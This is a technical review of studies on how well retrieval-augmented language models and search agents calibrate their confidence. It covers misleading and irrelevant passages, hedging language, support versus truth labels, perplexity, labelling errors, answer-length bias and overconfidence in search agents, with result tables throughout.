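Real search results seldom consist of one correct document and one incorrect one. Liu and colleagues (January 2026), who first called their method NAACL and later NOVA, started with ordinary Wikipedia searches. They shuffled the passages for each question and asked each model to state its confidence. Two of the four models are small reasoning models trained on the outputs of the much larger DeepSeek-R1.

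| Model | ECE, BM25 | ECE, Contriever | AUROC, BM25 | AUROC, Contriever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.409 | 0.423 | 0.571 | 0.552 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.489 | 0.680 | 0.635 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.448 | 0.454 | 0.657 | 0.672 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.552 | 0.583 | 0.605 | 0.613 |

An average ECE of 0.41 to 0.58 is very poor, and the two reasoning models did no better than the others. ECE differed greatly between the four sets of questions. It was between 0.167 and 0.270 on StrategyQA, whose questions have yes/no answers, and between 0.566 and 0.760 on Bamboogle, whose questions require the model to combine two facts. Guessing gets about half of the yes/no questions right, so a model that is always confident will have a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy on them.

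Changing the prompt didn't fix the poor calibration. Liu and colleagues tried a prompt that asked only for an answer and a confidence, one that also asked for step-by-step reasoning, and one that asked for a confidence at each reasoning step. Average ECE stayed above 0.4 for every combination of model, search method and prompt.

### Adding noise to a gold passage

These search results mix good and bad passages, so we can't tell from them which kind causes the errors. To find out, Liu and colleagues gave the models either a gold passage alone or a gold passage with two generated passages of a single kind. They tested two models with the gold passage in first, second and third place. The figures below are averages over the three positions and the four question sets.

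| Passages in the prompt | Llama-3.1-8B: ECE | Llama-3.1-8B: AUROC | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B: ECE | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold only | 0.093 | 0.684 | 0.108 | 0.653 |
| Gold and two topical | 0.142 | 0.580 | 0.131 | 0.598 |
| Gold and two irrelevant | 0.163 | 0.549 | 0.121 | 0.606 |
| Gold and two misleading | 0.492 | 0.504 | 0.491 | 0.494 |

Misleading passages do by far the most harm. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and on Bamboogle, they made the models' answers worse but left confidence about the same as with the gold passage alone, much as in the experiment on health questions.

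Useless passages have a smaller effect, but surprisingly they raise confidence. On the same two sets, models were more confident on average when topical or irrelevant passages were added to the gold one. In the Olympics example, adding a passage about sourdough would make the model more confident about the closing date. ECE rose too, so accuracy didn't improve enough to justify the extra confidence. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models become more confident simply because they have more text, but the comparison doesn't establish the reason.

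When Llama-3.1-8B answered without the gold passage, its average ECE was 0.258 with only topical passages, 0.273 with only irrelevant ones and 0.777 with only misleading ones. Including the gold passage therefore reduced ECE by about 40% or more when the other passages were topical or irrelevant, and by slightly less when they were misleading.

Without the gold passage, AUROC was 0.690 with topical passages and 0.738 with irrelevant ones, compared with 0.684 with the gold passage alone. AUROC is probably higher without the gold passage because the model must then rely on its parametric knowledge, and its confidence partly indicates which facts it knows. With a gold passage, it gets most questions right, and its few errors may be harder to recognize. Calibration and discrimination can therefore move in opposite directions when the evidence changes.

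Ordinary search results gave Llama-3.1-8B a higher ECE than generated passages that were all useless. The difference was largest on Bamboogle, where ECE was at least 0.566 with real results, compared with 0.331 with generated passages that were on topic and 0.225 with irrelevant ones. Some real passages may mislead the model without containing a false statement, for example by giving the right kind of fact about a person with a similar name. Tests with generated passages may therefore underestimate the harm from poor search results.

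The gold passage's position mattered mainly when the other passages were misleading. For Llama-3.1-8B, ECE was 0.525 with the gold passage first and 0.445 with it last, while AUROC rose from 0.431 to 0.599. The reasoning model's ECE also improved, from 0.509 to 0.462. When the other passages were useless, moving the gold passage changed average ECE by at most 0.01.

This reverses the order effect on the health questions, where putting the correct document first worked better. Differences between the experiments could explain the reversal. Han and colleagues paired one correct document with one incorrect one and scored an immediate YES or NO, while Liu and colleagues set one gold passage against two misleading ones and let the models reason before answering. There is no good basis yet for a general rule about where to put the most reliable passage.

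### One gold passage among many useless ones

Zhou and colleagues tested larger sets of passages. They used RGB, a collection of factual questions for testing RAG systems. Llama-3.1-8B answered the English questions and Qwen2.5-7B the Chinese ones. They chose negative passages that resembled the question in wording or meaning, so most of these are probably topical rather than irrelevant. The table shows the Brier score for three of their nine confidence measures. "Agreement" is how much 16 repeated samples agree. "Verbal" is the confidence the model states in the same reply as its answer. "Similarity" is a score based on how alike the sampled answers are.

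| Confidence measure | No passages | Ten negative | One gold, nine negative | Five gold, five negative | One gold, 19 negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, English | 0.127 | 0.192 | 0.026 | 0.010 | 0.028 |
| Agreement, Chinese | 0.250 | 0.261 | 0.078 | 0.150 | 0.075 |
| Verbal, English | 0.445 | 0.139 | 0.208 | 0.023 | 0.042 |
| Verbal, Chinese | 0.477 | 0.441 | 0.119 | 0.242 | 0.124 |
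| Similarity, English | 0.202 | 0.232 | 0.289 | 0.271 | 0.260 |
| Similarity, Chinese | 0.247 | 0.282 | 0.299 | 0.271 | 0.284 |

With agreement as the measure, one gold passage among nine negative ones gives a better Brier score than no passages, and a much better one than ten negative passages. Raising the number of negative passages from nine to 19 makes almost no difference. Replacing four of the negative passages with gold ones improves the score in English but worsens it in Chinese.

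For the Chinese questions, the Brier score reflects little of the damage from the ten negative passages. It rose only from 0.250 to 0.261, while Qwen's accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 41.1% to 16.8%. Forecasting the average accuracy for every answer would score 0.242 without passages and 0.140 with the ten negative ones, so Qwen's gap from this constant forecast grew from 0.008 to 0.121. Errors had become so common that they should have been easier to predict, which would have lowered the Brier score, but worse calibration offset this.

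In Zhou and colleagues' reliability diagrams, the models were strongly overconfident when given ten negative passages, including on questions they could reliably answer without passages. With one gold passage, they were usually underconfident, except on questions to which they had no answer of their own.

The similarity measure, by contrast, gets worse when a gold passage is present. It probably gives middling confidence even when nearly all answers are right. For example, a correct answer with a confidence of 0.46 has a squared error of 0.29, close to the scores in the table. A RAG system that relied on this measure would seem badly calibrated when its evidence was good.

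### Hedging in the wording of answers

Most users see only the text of an answer, where the model may express doubt with hedges such as "likely" or "possibly". *BLUFF-1000* tests whether this wording reflects the quality of the sources. Each of its 500 questions comes with one clear set of sources and one ambiguous set, so each model gives 1,000 responses. A model that adjusts its wording properly would hedge more with the ambiguous set.

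The *BLUFF-1000* project page reports a mismatch between hedging and source quality in all seven models tested, but the paper describes its results as "initial indications". The project's code page, *BLUFF-1000 Benchmark* (2025), lists GPT-4o, Gemini, Llama 2 and Mistral-7B among the models it supports. The evidence therefore covers some larger and closed models, but not the current ones.

One of the project's measures, the Verbal Uncertainty Index, combines two shares. Hedge precision is the share of hedged answers that are wrong, and hedge recall is the share of wrong answers that contain a hedge. The index is their harmonic mean, known as the F1 score. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), which studied hedges that models add without being asked, supplies figures for an example. There, 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong and 24.7% of wrong answers had a hedge, so the index would be:

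2 × 0.640 × 0.247 / (0.640 + 0.247) = 0.36

The wording in that study had an AUROC of 0.56 for telling right answers from wrong ones, only slightly better than chance. This suggests that hedging can be a weak signal even without poor search results, though it isn't evidence about retrieval.

The index wrongly counts a hedge on a correct answer as a mistake. If the sources give an answer a 60% chance of being right, "likely" is appropriate whether or not the answer is correct. The project's other new measure, the Ambiguity Sensitivity Index, avoids this problem by comparing how confident the same model is, and how much it hedges, when the sources are clear and when they are ambiguous.

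When a model hedges, its hedges can still be informative. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) tested a system whose answers separate what the documents support from what the model adds "as far as I know". The table groups answers by the wording of the second part.

| Wording | Qwen: answers | Qwen: accuracy | Llama: answers | Llama: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 626 | 79.9% | 1,025 | 70.9% |
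| "I believe", "likely" | 120 | 41.7% | 484 | 51.2% |
| "not sure", "possibly" | 99 | 28.3% | 237 | 30.0% |
| None of these | 1,758 | 58.7% | 712 | 61.1% |

The wording ranks the answers in the right order for both models. But Qwen's "likely" answers were right less than half the time, and two thirds of its answers had none of these words. A reader would learn little from the wording of those answers, although four in ten were wrong.

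### Why the results seem to disagree

Liu and colleagues found that useless passages harm calibration even when a gold passage is present, while Zhou and colleagues found that the models became well calibrated with one gold passage among nine useless ones. These findings are compatible because the studies use different baselines. Liu and colleagues start from a gold passage alone, so extra passages can make calibration worse. Zhou and colleagues start from no passages or ten useless ones, and a gold passage improves on both. For Llama-3.1-8B, ECE is 0.258 with only topical passages, 0.142 when two of them accompany a gold passage, and 0.093 with the gold passage alone.

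The source of confidence matters as well. With the same model and the same English questions, ten negative passages worsened the Brier score for agreement from 0.127 to 0.192 but improved the score for verbal confidence from 0.445 to 0.139. Researchers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether useless passages help calibration, depending on which of the two scores they reported.

Verbal confidence was also less stable. For the English questions, its Brier score was 0.208 with one gold and nine negative passages but 0.042 with one gold and 19 negative passages. Adding ten useless passages is unlikely to have made the model that much more reliable. The method of eliciting confidence also affected the score. When the model had to give several candidate answers in the same reply, the English score was 0.182 with nine negative passages and 0.179 with 19. The evidence that one gold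 passage restores calibration is therefore much stronger for agreement than for verbal confidence.

Another part of the disagreement comes from unanswered questions. Han and colleagues forced a YES or NO for every question, so the hardest questions always counted. Zhou and colleagues left abstentions out of their main Brier scores, because a refusal has no answer whose confidence could be right or wrong. This can change a score even if no confidence changes. Suppose a model gives ten answers a confidence of 0.9 and five are correct:

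| Answers that count | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | (5 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.81)/10 = 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Without four wrong answers | (5 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81)/6 = 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Without four correct answers | (1 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.81)/6 = 0.68 | 0.73 |

If useless passages lead the model to decline four questions, its calibration seems to improve greatly when it would have got them wrong and to get much worse when it would have got them right. These refusals may account for some of the improvement in the English verbal score, but the published scores don't separate their effect from real changes in confidence.

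Leaving out abstentions noticeably changed Qwen's Brier score only in the condition with ten negative passages. There, Qwen declined 36.3% of the questions, and including the abstentions raised the score from 0.261 to 0.325. It declined 2.7% without passages and none with one gold and nine negative passages, and in both of these conditions the two versions of the score differ by no more than 0.005.

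## Does confidence track whether an answer is true or whether the documents support it?

Studies of RAG label answers either by comparing them with a known correct answer, which tests whether they are true, or by checking whether the retrieved passages support them. The two labels can differ when the passages lack the answer or contain a wrong one, so a confidence score can predict one label well and the other badly.

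### Four kinds of answer

Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, call a claim factual if it is true, whatever the passages contain. They call it faithful if it follows from the passages. For the question about when the 2022 Winter Olympics ended, this gives four cases:

| | The passages support the answer | The passages do not support it |
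|---|---|---|
| **True** | "20 February", with the gold passage | "20 February", from the model's weights, with only the monobob passage |
| **False** | "27 February", copied from a misleading passage | "25 February", a wrong guess, with only the monobob passage |

The word "hallucination" can mean either a false claim or an unsupported one. Some researchers use it for any claim that the passages don't support, including the true answer in the top right cell. Fadeeva and colleagues argue that it should mean a false claim, because users mainly want to avoid errors. But support also matters when users need to check an answer against its source.

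True but unsupported claims can be very common. Fadeeva and colleagues had Llama 3B Instruct write long answers to 76 questions, using three Wikipedia passages for each. They split the answers into single claims and found that 91.0% were true but the passages supported only 37.3%, so at least 85% of the unsupported claims were true. The prompt asked the model to draw equally on the passages and its own knowledge, so an ordinary RAG system would probably produce fewer such claims.

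Conflicting evidence complicates the table because the passages can both support and contradict a claim. Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, give the example of a claim that fewer than 40,626 coronavirus cases had been confirmed by 10 February 2020. One version of a Wikipedia paragraph gives 40,625 cases and another gives 40,627. Of their 2,000 test claims, 1,196 had both supporting and contradicting evidence.

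Jenkins and Cardei's method returns one set of supporting passages and one set of contradicting passages. If the search found a supporting passage, the first set has a preset probability, such as 90%, of including at least one, provided that new claims resemble those used to set up the method. The second set has the same guarantee for contradicting passages. Jenkins and Cardei warn that "Inclusion is not truth", since a passage can support a claim and still be wrong.

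### One score, two labels

Suppose a system answers ten questions. Four answers are true and supported, two are true but unsupported, three are false but supported, and one is false and unsupported. The system gives every supported answer a confidence of 0.9 and every unsupported one 0.6.

| Label | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 0.25 | 0.115 | 1 |
| True | 0.25 | 0.315 | 0.46 |

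The confidence ranks the answers perfectly by support and slightly worse than chance by truth. ECE happens to be the same for both labels. When the label is truth, nearly all of the error comes from the false answers with a confidence of 0.9, and when it is support, most of the error comes from the unsupported answers, which have a confidence of 0.6.

Fadeeva and colleagues tested several scores against both labels on Llama 3B's claims. One score, AlignScore, comes from a separate small model trained to judge whether one text supports another.

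| Score | AUROC for support, all claims | AUROC for truth, unsupported claims only |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the claim, with the passages in the prompt | 0.614 | 0.538 |
| Probability of the same words, without the passages | 0.273 | 0.667 |
| P(True) | 0.447 | 0.463 |
| AlignScore | 0.856 | 0.477 |

AlignScore best predicts whether the passages support a claim, but it doesn't help identify which unsupported claims are true. The best predictor of that is the claim's probability without the passages. This probability has an AUROC far below 0.5 for support, probably because the claims that are most likely given the model's weights alone are often missing from the passages. The two columns cover different sets of claims, so the gap between them only roughly measures how much the label matters.

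Calibration provides a more direct comparison. Fadeeva and colleagues found that AlignScore had an ECE of 0.05 when measured against support and 0.40 against truth. Just over a third of the claims were supported, but over nine tenths were true, so a well-calibrated probability of support was much too low as a probability of truth.

Fadeeva and colleagues connect the two probabilities with this formula:

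P(true) = P(supported) × P(true | supported) + P(unsupported) × P(true | unsupported)

Suppose a claim has a 0.8 chance of being supported, and 60% of unsupported claims are true. If the passages are reliable and 95% of supported claims are true, the claim has a 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.88 chance of being true. If misleading passages reduce the 95% to 50%, the chance falls to 0.52. Supported claims are then less likely to be true than unsupported ones, so a score that ranks claims by support tends to rank false claims above true ones.

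Fadeeva and colleagues showed this shift in an experiment with short factual questions. They measured how well each score picked out wrong answers, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. When they replaced half the passages with unrelated ones, AlignScore scored 0.234 and the probability without the passages scored 0.220. When GPT-4o instead rewrote half the passages to contain plausible errors, the probability without the passages rose to 0.412, while AlignScore fell to −0.028 because checking an answer against the passages doesn't help when the error comes from the passages.

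### Why token probabilities mix memory and evidence

Token probabilities depend on the prompt and on what the model learned in training. Computing them does not involve checking whether the answer is true or whether the passages support it.

Researchers often turn these probabilities into **perplexity**, which for an answer of T tokens is:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) × Σₜ log pₜ )

Perplexity is 1 divided by the T-th root of the answer's probability. For "20 February", that root was about 0.85, so perplexity is about 1.18. The lowest possible value is 1, which occurs when every token has probability 1. Higher values mean that the model gave the answer's tokens lower probabilities on average.

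An answer can have low perplexity because the model saw it many times in training. If the model learned the closing date that way, "20 February" has low perplexity even when the only passage is about the monobob. A common misconception can have low perplexity for the same reason. An answer can also have low perplexity because it appears in the prompt, so a misleading passage can have this effect on "27 February". This fits Han and colleagues' finding that replacing a correct health document with an incorrect one barely lowered confidence.

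Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *INTRYGUE*, studied how this copying works inside open models of 4 to 13 billion parameters. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Some of them, called **induction heads**, continue patterns from earlier in the text. If a passage contains "closed on 20 February" and the model has just written "closed on" in its answer, an induction head makes "20" more likely to come next.

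Kuleshova and colleagues tested whether these heads affect confidence, using correct answers to questions about a given text. They replaced the output of the five strongest induction heads with its average value, which removes what the heads contribute to a particular answer. The correct answer became less likely and entropy rose, meaning that the model spread its probability more widely over possible next tokens. Doing the same to five random heads had a smaller effect.

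The induction heads also had the opposite effect indirectly, by activating "entropy neurons" in the model's last layer, which spread the probability more evenly over the possible tokens. Kuleshova and colleagues think this is why an answer copied correctly from a passage can still look uncertain. They also warn that their score, which adjusts entropy for copying, will show low uncertainty when a model copies false information.

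### When perplexity stops detecting unsupported answers

Ansari and Agrahari (2026), in *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*, tested whether perplexity can indicate that an answer lacks support. They used four open models of about 4 to 14 billion parameters and questions from HotpotQA and SQuAD. They had the models write supported answers and versions with one unsupported change, such as a different name or date. They matched the two groups by word count so that length couldn't show which answers had been edited.

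Length alone had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.53 after matching, while perplexity had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.91 in all eight combinations of model and question set. This is a strong result, but the test favours perplexity. The editing instructions made the model write a detail it might not otherwise have chosen, and Ansari and Agrahari then measured perplexity without those instructions, so the changed detail probably raised it. When a model makes a mistake without such instructions, it is usually because it assigned the wrong words a high probability.

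They next looked at answers that the models had written normally. Each row below covers 100 answers.

| Model and questions | Passages | Supported answers | Unsupported answers | AUROC of perplexity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, HotpotQA | 1 | 29 | 71 | 0.285 (0.180 to 0.400) |
| Gemma-3-4B, HotpotQA | 2 | 70 | 30 | 0.754 (0.644 to 0.852) |
| Qwen2.5-14B, SQuAD | 1 | 7 | 93 | 0.200 (0.069 to 0.398) |
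| Qwen2.5-14B, SQuAD | 2 | 57 | 43 | 0.757 (0.658 to 0.847) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA | 2 | 58 | 42 | 0.634 (0.521 to 0.746) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA | 4 | 67 | 33 | 0.620 (0.501 to 0.735) |

With one passage, unsupported answers tended to have lower perplexity than supported ones under both Gemma and Qwen. Ansari and Agrahari explain that the single passage often lacked the deciding fact, so the models filled it in from their weights. With two passages, perplexity had an AUROC of about 0.75 for both models. In repeated samples with one passage, perplexity was also worse at identifying unsupported answers where they were more common.

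The reversal is probably real for these two models, since both intervals lie below 0.5, but its size is very uncertain. The result for Qwen depends on only seven supported answers. Ansari and Agrahari also tested five cases with one passage and highlighted these two because they were prone to reversal. The results for two passages come from a separate run, so the recovery may partly reflect a different sample of answers.

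The support label may also explain some of the reversal. Ansari and Agrahari found that some answers declined the question but repeated names from it that weren't in the passage, so they could count as unsupported. A reply such as "The passage does not give the closing date of the 2022 Olympics" is sensible and easy to predict. Other unsupported answers may have been true, but the study didn't label truth in this test. So perplexity could rank answers well by truth even if it ranks them badly by support.

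The result was much weaker on RAGTruth, a collection of RAG answers in which people marked the unsupported parts. On 875 of its answers, perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.584, ranging from 0.515 to 0.615 across the four models. Other models had written these answers, which might have made perplexity less informative, but it did no better overall when Kuleshova and colleagues calculated it for three models' own RAGTruth answers (0.64, 0.48 and 0.46). The AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.91 are therefore weak evidence of how well perplexity would find the mistakes that RAG systems normally make.

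### How should uncertainty change when documents are added?

*Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) proposes five axioms. Each compares a model's uncertainty about its answer with and without documents. The main example is the name of Manchester United's stadium, Old Trafford.

| Axiom | Answer without documents | Answer with documents | What the documents do | Uncertainty should |
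|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old Trafford | Old Trafford | Support the answer | Fall |
| 2 | Wembley | Wembley | Contradict the answer | Rise |
| 3 | Wembley | Old Trafford | Contradict the first answer and support the second | Fall |
| 4 | Old Trafford | Wembley | Support the first answer and contradict the second | Rise |
| 5 | Old Trafford | Old Trafford | Neither, because they are unrelated | Stay about the same |

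Axioms 1, 2 and 5 rest on intuition. Soudani and colleagues derive axioms 3 and 4 from the premise that a false answer should always have higher uncertainty than a true one. This standard is very strict, because a score that met it would have an AUROC of 1.

They tested seven measures of uncertainty on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2-chat and Mistral. Each measure uses ten sampled answers. Predictive entropy averages how improbable the samples are, and semantic entropy first groups the samples that mean the same thing. Two more measures are versions of these that give more weight to the words that matter most. The other three (eigenvalue, eccentricity and degree) use only the similarity between samples.

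On average, all seven measures satisfied axioms 1 and 3 but mostly violated axioms 2 and 4. The table shows how often four of the measures moved in the right direction for Llama 2 on PopQA, using passages retrieved by Contriever.

| Measure | Axiom 1 | Axiom 2 | Axiom 3 | Axiom 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | 66% | 42% | 88% | 38% |
| Semantic entropy | 72% | 32% | 94% | 29% |
| Eigenvalue | 55% | 7% | 93% | 21% |
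| Eccentricity | 52% | 7% | 87% | 18% |

The pattern arose because adding almost any document lowered uncertainty. For Mistral on PopQA, the degree measure fell from 0.48 without documents to 0.03 with a relevant document and 0.05 with an irrelevant one. A measure that always falls when documents are added will satisfy axioms 1 and 3 even if it doesn't respond to their content. The failures were not universal, as predictive entropy satisfied axiom 4 for 67% of the relevant questions on TriviaQA.

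The results for axiom 5 were mixed. Soudani and colleagues count a measure as passing if they find no significant change in it when a model keeps its answer after receiving an irrelevant document, so a small sample makes passing easier. For Llama 2, all seven measures rose significantly on TriviaQA, while several passed on PopQA. For Mistral, every measure passed on PopQA but not on the other two question sets.

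The test of axiom 2 is also weaker than it appears. In their main version, Soudani and colleagues assumed, without checking, that the documents contradicted the answer whenever it was wrong, although some of the documents may have been useless rather than contradictory. When they supplied a document known to be relevant, all seven measures still fell on average, but none of the changes was statistically significant.

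The axioms also assume that the documents are true and don't contradict one another. A supported answer is then always true, so the two labels agree. Misleading passages break this assumption. If a model already answers "Wembley" and a false passage confirms it, axiom 1, taken literally, would require the model to become less uncertain of a wrong answer. That may be reasonable for a reader who can't check the passage, but confidence then measures support rather than truth.

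### Errors in the labels

Researchers' labels contain errors whether they are meant to record truth or support. Liu and colleagues' test for truth can mark a reply as correct even if it gives two dates. Soudani and colleagues require an exact match, which rejects correct answers that are worded differently.

Many studies of confidence instead use ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap designed for summaries. It finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps, and its usual form is:

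ROUGE-L = 2 × shared words / (words in the answer + words in the reference)

If the reference is "20 February", the wrong answer "27 February" shares one word with it and scores 2/4, or 0.5. The correct answer "The closing ceremony of the Winter Olympics took place on 20 February 2022" shares two words and scores 4/15, or about 0.27. The common cut-off of 0.3 therefore misgrades both answers.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares ROUGE-L with GPT-4o mini as ways of labeling answers that models gave without documents. For Mistral-7B on a set of real search queries, the AUROC of perplexity was 0.852 with the ROUGE labels and 0.584 with the GPT-4o mini labels. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop, but it divides by the lower score. Measured from the higher score, the drop is about 31%. On 200 answers that people also checked, agreement with the human labels was 0.723 for GPT-4o mini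 and 0.142 for ROUGE. That sample deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary answers.

It can be harder to label correctly whether a passage supports a claim than whether the claim is true. When two people labelled 100 of Fadeeva and colleagues' claims, they agreed on truth for 87% and on support for 78%. One claim was that the best time to harvest chestnuts is during their 10 to 30 days of ripening. The passage mentioned this period but didn't call it the best time to harvest, and AlignScore gave the claim an intermediate score of 0.61.

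Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, work out how wrong labels affect AUROC. Let u be the share of answers labelled correct that really are correct, and v the share of answers labelled wrong that really are wrong. If the errors in the labels are unrelated to the confidence score, their result simplifies to:

measured AUROC = ½ + (true AUROC − ½) × (u + v − 1)

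If 90% of labels are correct both among claims labelled true and among claims labelled false, a true AUROC of 0.8 is measured as 0.74. Fadeeva and colleagues' automatic labels were about 90% reliable for claims labelled true but only about 40% reliable for those labelled false or unverifiable, which would make a true AUROC of 0.8 appear as 0.59. They therefore rechecked every claim in the second group by hand, raising overall label accuracy from 78% to 91%.

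Random errors like these make every score look worse, but they don't change which score is best as long as u + v is greater than 1. Errors related to the confidence score are more serious, because they can make a useless score look good.

### Answer length as a hidden cause

Answer length can create errors of this kind. Suppose a system gives four short answers and four long ones, and two of each are correct. Its confidence depends only on length, with 0.9 for short answers and 0.6 for long ones, so its true AUROC is 0.5. If the labelling method marks all the long answers as wrong, the measured AUROC is 10/12, or 0.83, and confidence wrongly appears to separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

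Santilli and colleagues found this problem when they compared eight confidence methods, using seven ways of labelling answers from four models of about 7 billion parameters. Most of the questions came without documents. Answer length looked competitive as a confidence score when the labels were based on word overlap or text similarity, but it ranked last when model judges supplied the labels. Human labels for 450 answers agreed best with those from the model judges.

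*The Illusion of Progress* shows that this effect is easy to produce. Repeating an answer's sentences adds no information, but four repetitions raised the AUROC measured with ROUGE labels from 0.852 to 0.964 on the search queries.

Length can also help predict errors, since wrong answers are sometimes longer. With labels from the model judge, *The Illusion of Progress* reports an average AUROC of 0.693 for the length of Mistral's answers, compared with 0.635 for perplexity. Ansari and Agrahari match answers by length, which removes this signal along with any bias in the labels. Their results therefore show what perplexity adds to length, which may differ from how well perplexity works on unmatched answers.

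This may also help explain a puzzling result for RAGTruth. Kuleshova and colleagues scored the same answers to search questions by perplexity and by the probability of the whole answer. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.46 to 0.64, while whole-answer probability had 0.67 to 0.75. The main difference is that only perplexity corrects for length. A longer answer has a lower probability and more places where an unsupported claim could appear, so length may account for much of whole-answer probability's advantage.

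Model judges reduce the length problem but can introduce others. Santilli and colleagues point out that if the same model supplies the confidence and judges the answers, its mistakes may affect both. They also suggest that an answer's vocabulary or style could influence a judge. This could matter for verbal confidence, because a judge biased towards assertive wording may mark a confidently worded wrong answer as correct.

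## Are models that search the web for themselves better or worse calibrated?

In the experiments above, the model was given the passages in its prompt. A search agent is a language model that finds its own evidence. It writes a query, reads the results and decides whether to search again, open a page or answer. Searching can make a model more confident in its wrong answers and still improve its overall calibration, because the model also gets more answers right. On hard questions, the frontier agents of 2026 are often badly overconfident.

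### How a search agent works

*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had two tools. One sent a query to Google and returned the top ten results, each with a title, a short extract and a link. The other opened a page and summarized the parts relevant to the agent's goal. The agents could use these tools up to 80 times per question. They averaged about 32 steps on BrowseComp, an OpenAI set of questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check.

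One of these questions asks for a headmaster of the 1940s to 1960s who taught a future Nobel laureate and became an ambassador in the 1970s. An agent worked through it as follows, giving its confidence at each step:

| Step | Action | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches for a headmaster who became an ambassador in the 1970s | 70% |
| 2 | Rewords the same search | 65% |
| 3 | Searches for a headmaster whose student won a Nobel Prize | 60% |
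| 4 | Combines the two clues in one search | 55% |
| 5 | Opens the Wikipedia page on Francis L. Bartels | 85% |
| 6 | Searches for Nobel laureates who attended his school | 90% |
| 7 | Opens a page to confirm the answer | 95% |

With fixed retrieval, the model would have had to answer from the results of the first search, but the agent was able to change direction twice. However, further searching can also reinforce an agent's mistake. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) found in *K-BrowseComp* that agents sometimes settle on a plausible candidate before checking every clue, and then search only for material about that candidate. One agent, asked to find a song from a particular television drama, settled on the wrong drama early and returned a song from that one. Evidence gathered this way can seem consistent because the agent never looked elsewhere.

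### Confidence in wrong answers

In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran a pilot study in January 2026 with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model with 3 billion parameters. The model answered first without tools, then with a tool that the prompt told it how to use, and then with the same tool after reinforcement learning, which trained it by rewarding successful tool use. The tool was search for factual questions and a Python interpreter for mathematics.

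The comparison of the model's verbal confidence covers only the questions that it got wrong in all three settings, while the accuracy figures below cover all the questions.

| Questions | Confidence when wrong: no tool | Prompted tool use | Trained tool use | Accuracy: no tool | Prompted tool use | Trained tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (search) | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 | 15.5% | 34.3% | 43.1% |
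| HotpotQA (search) | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 | 18.7% | 22.4% | 27.4% |
| AIME 2024 (code) | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 | 12.2% | 4.4% | 18.2% |
| AIME 2025 (code) | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 | 15.7% | 5.8% | 19.8% |
| MATH-500 (code) | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 | 63.4% | 48.6% | 77.0% |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and code made it less confident in them. The differences between no tool and trained tool use were statistically significant. Xuan and colleagues describe the search tool as web search, but the pilot probably used a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, because its accuracies match those of a later experiment that used one.

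This measure leaves out the correct answers, so it can't show whether calibration got better or worse overall. We can roughly estimate the overall gap between confidence and accuracy by treating the confidence on wrong answers as typical of all answers and subtracting the accuracy. On Natural Questions without tools, the gap is 0.879 − 0.155, or about 0.72. With trained search it is about 0.52, close to the ECE of 0.528 that Xuan and colleagues report for that setting. Calibration probably improved a good deal, because accuracy rose by 28 points and confidence by only 7. On HotpotQA, where accuracy rose by 9 points, calibration probably got slightly worse, from an estimated gap of about 0.67 to a reported ECE of 0.699.

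The measure can also make a tool look better than it is. When the model used code without training, its confidence in wrong answers on MATH-500 fell by 0.058, but its accuracy fell by 14.8 points and, by the same estimate, the gap grew from 0.34 to 0.43.

Better search results can make a large difference to calibration. Xuan and colleagues also tested the trained search model on SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 short factual questions. With the Wikipedia copy, it answered 34.8% correctly and had an ECE of 0.610. With a commercial web search service, it answered 76.2% correctly, so its ECE would have been only 0.24 even if it had been certain of every answer.

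### Why search might raise confidence

Xuan and colleagues suggest that the two tools differ in the feedback they give. A Python interpreter reports an error when a program fails, but a search engine nearly always returns results, whether or not they help. The model may then treat having searched as a sign that its answer is correct, especially when the results share words with the question. This would fit Liu and colleagues' finding that even irrelevant passages can raise confidence.

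The explanation is still a hypothesis, because the pilot didn't vary the feedback on its own. It tested search only on factual questions and code only on mathematics, so the type of question could account for some of the difference. Confidence on the mathematics questions also started at about 0.97, which left it little room to rise. A more direct test would compare an ordinary search engine with one that reports when it has found nothing relevant, using the same questions for both.

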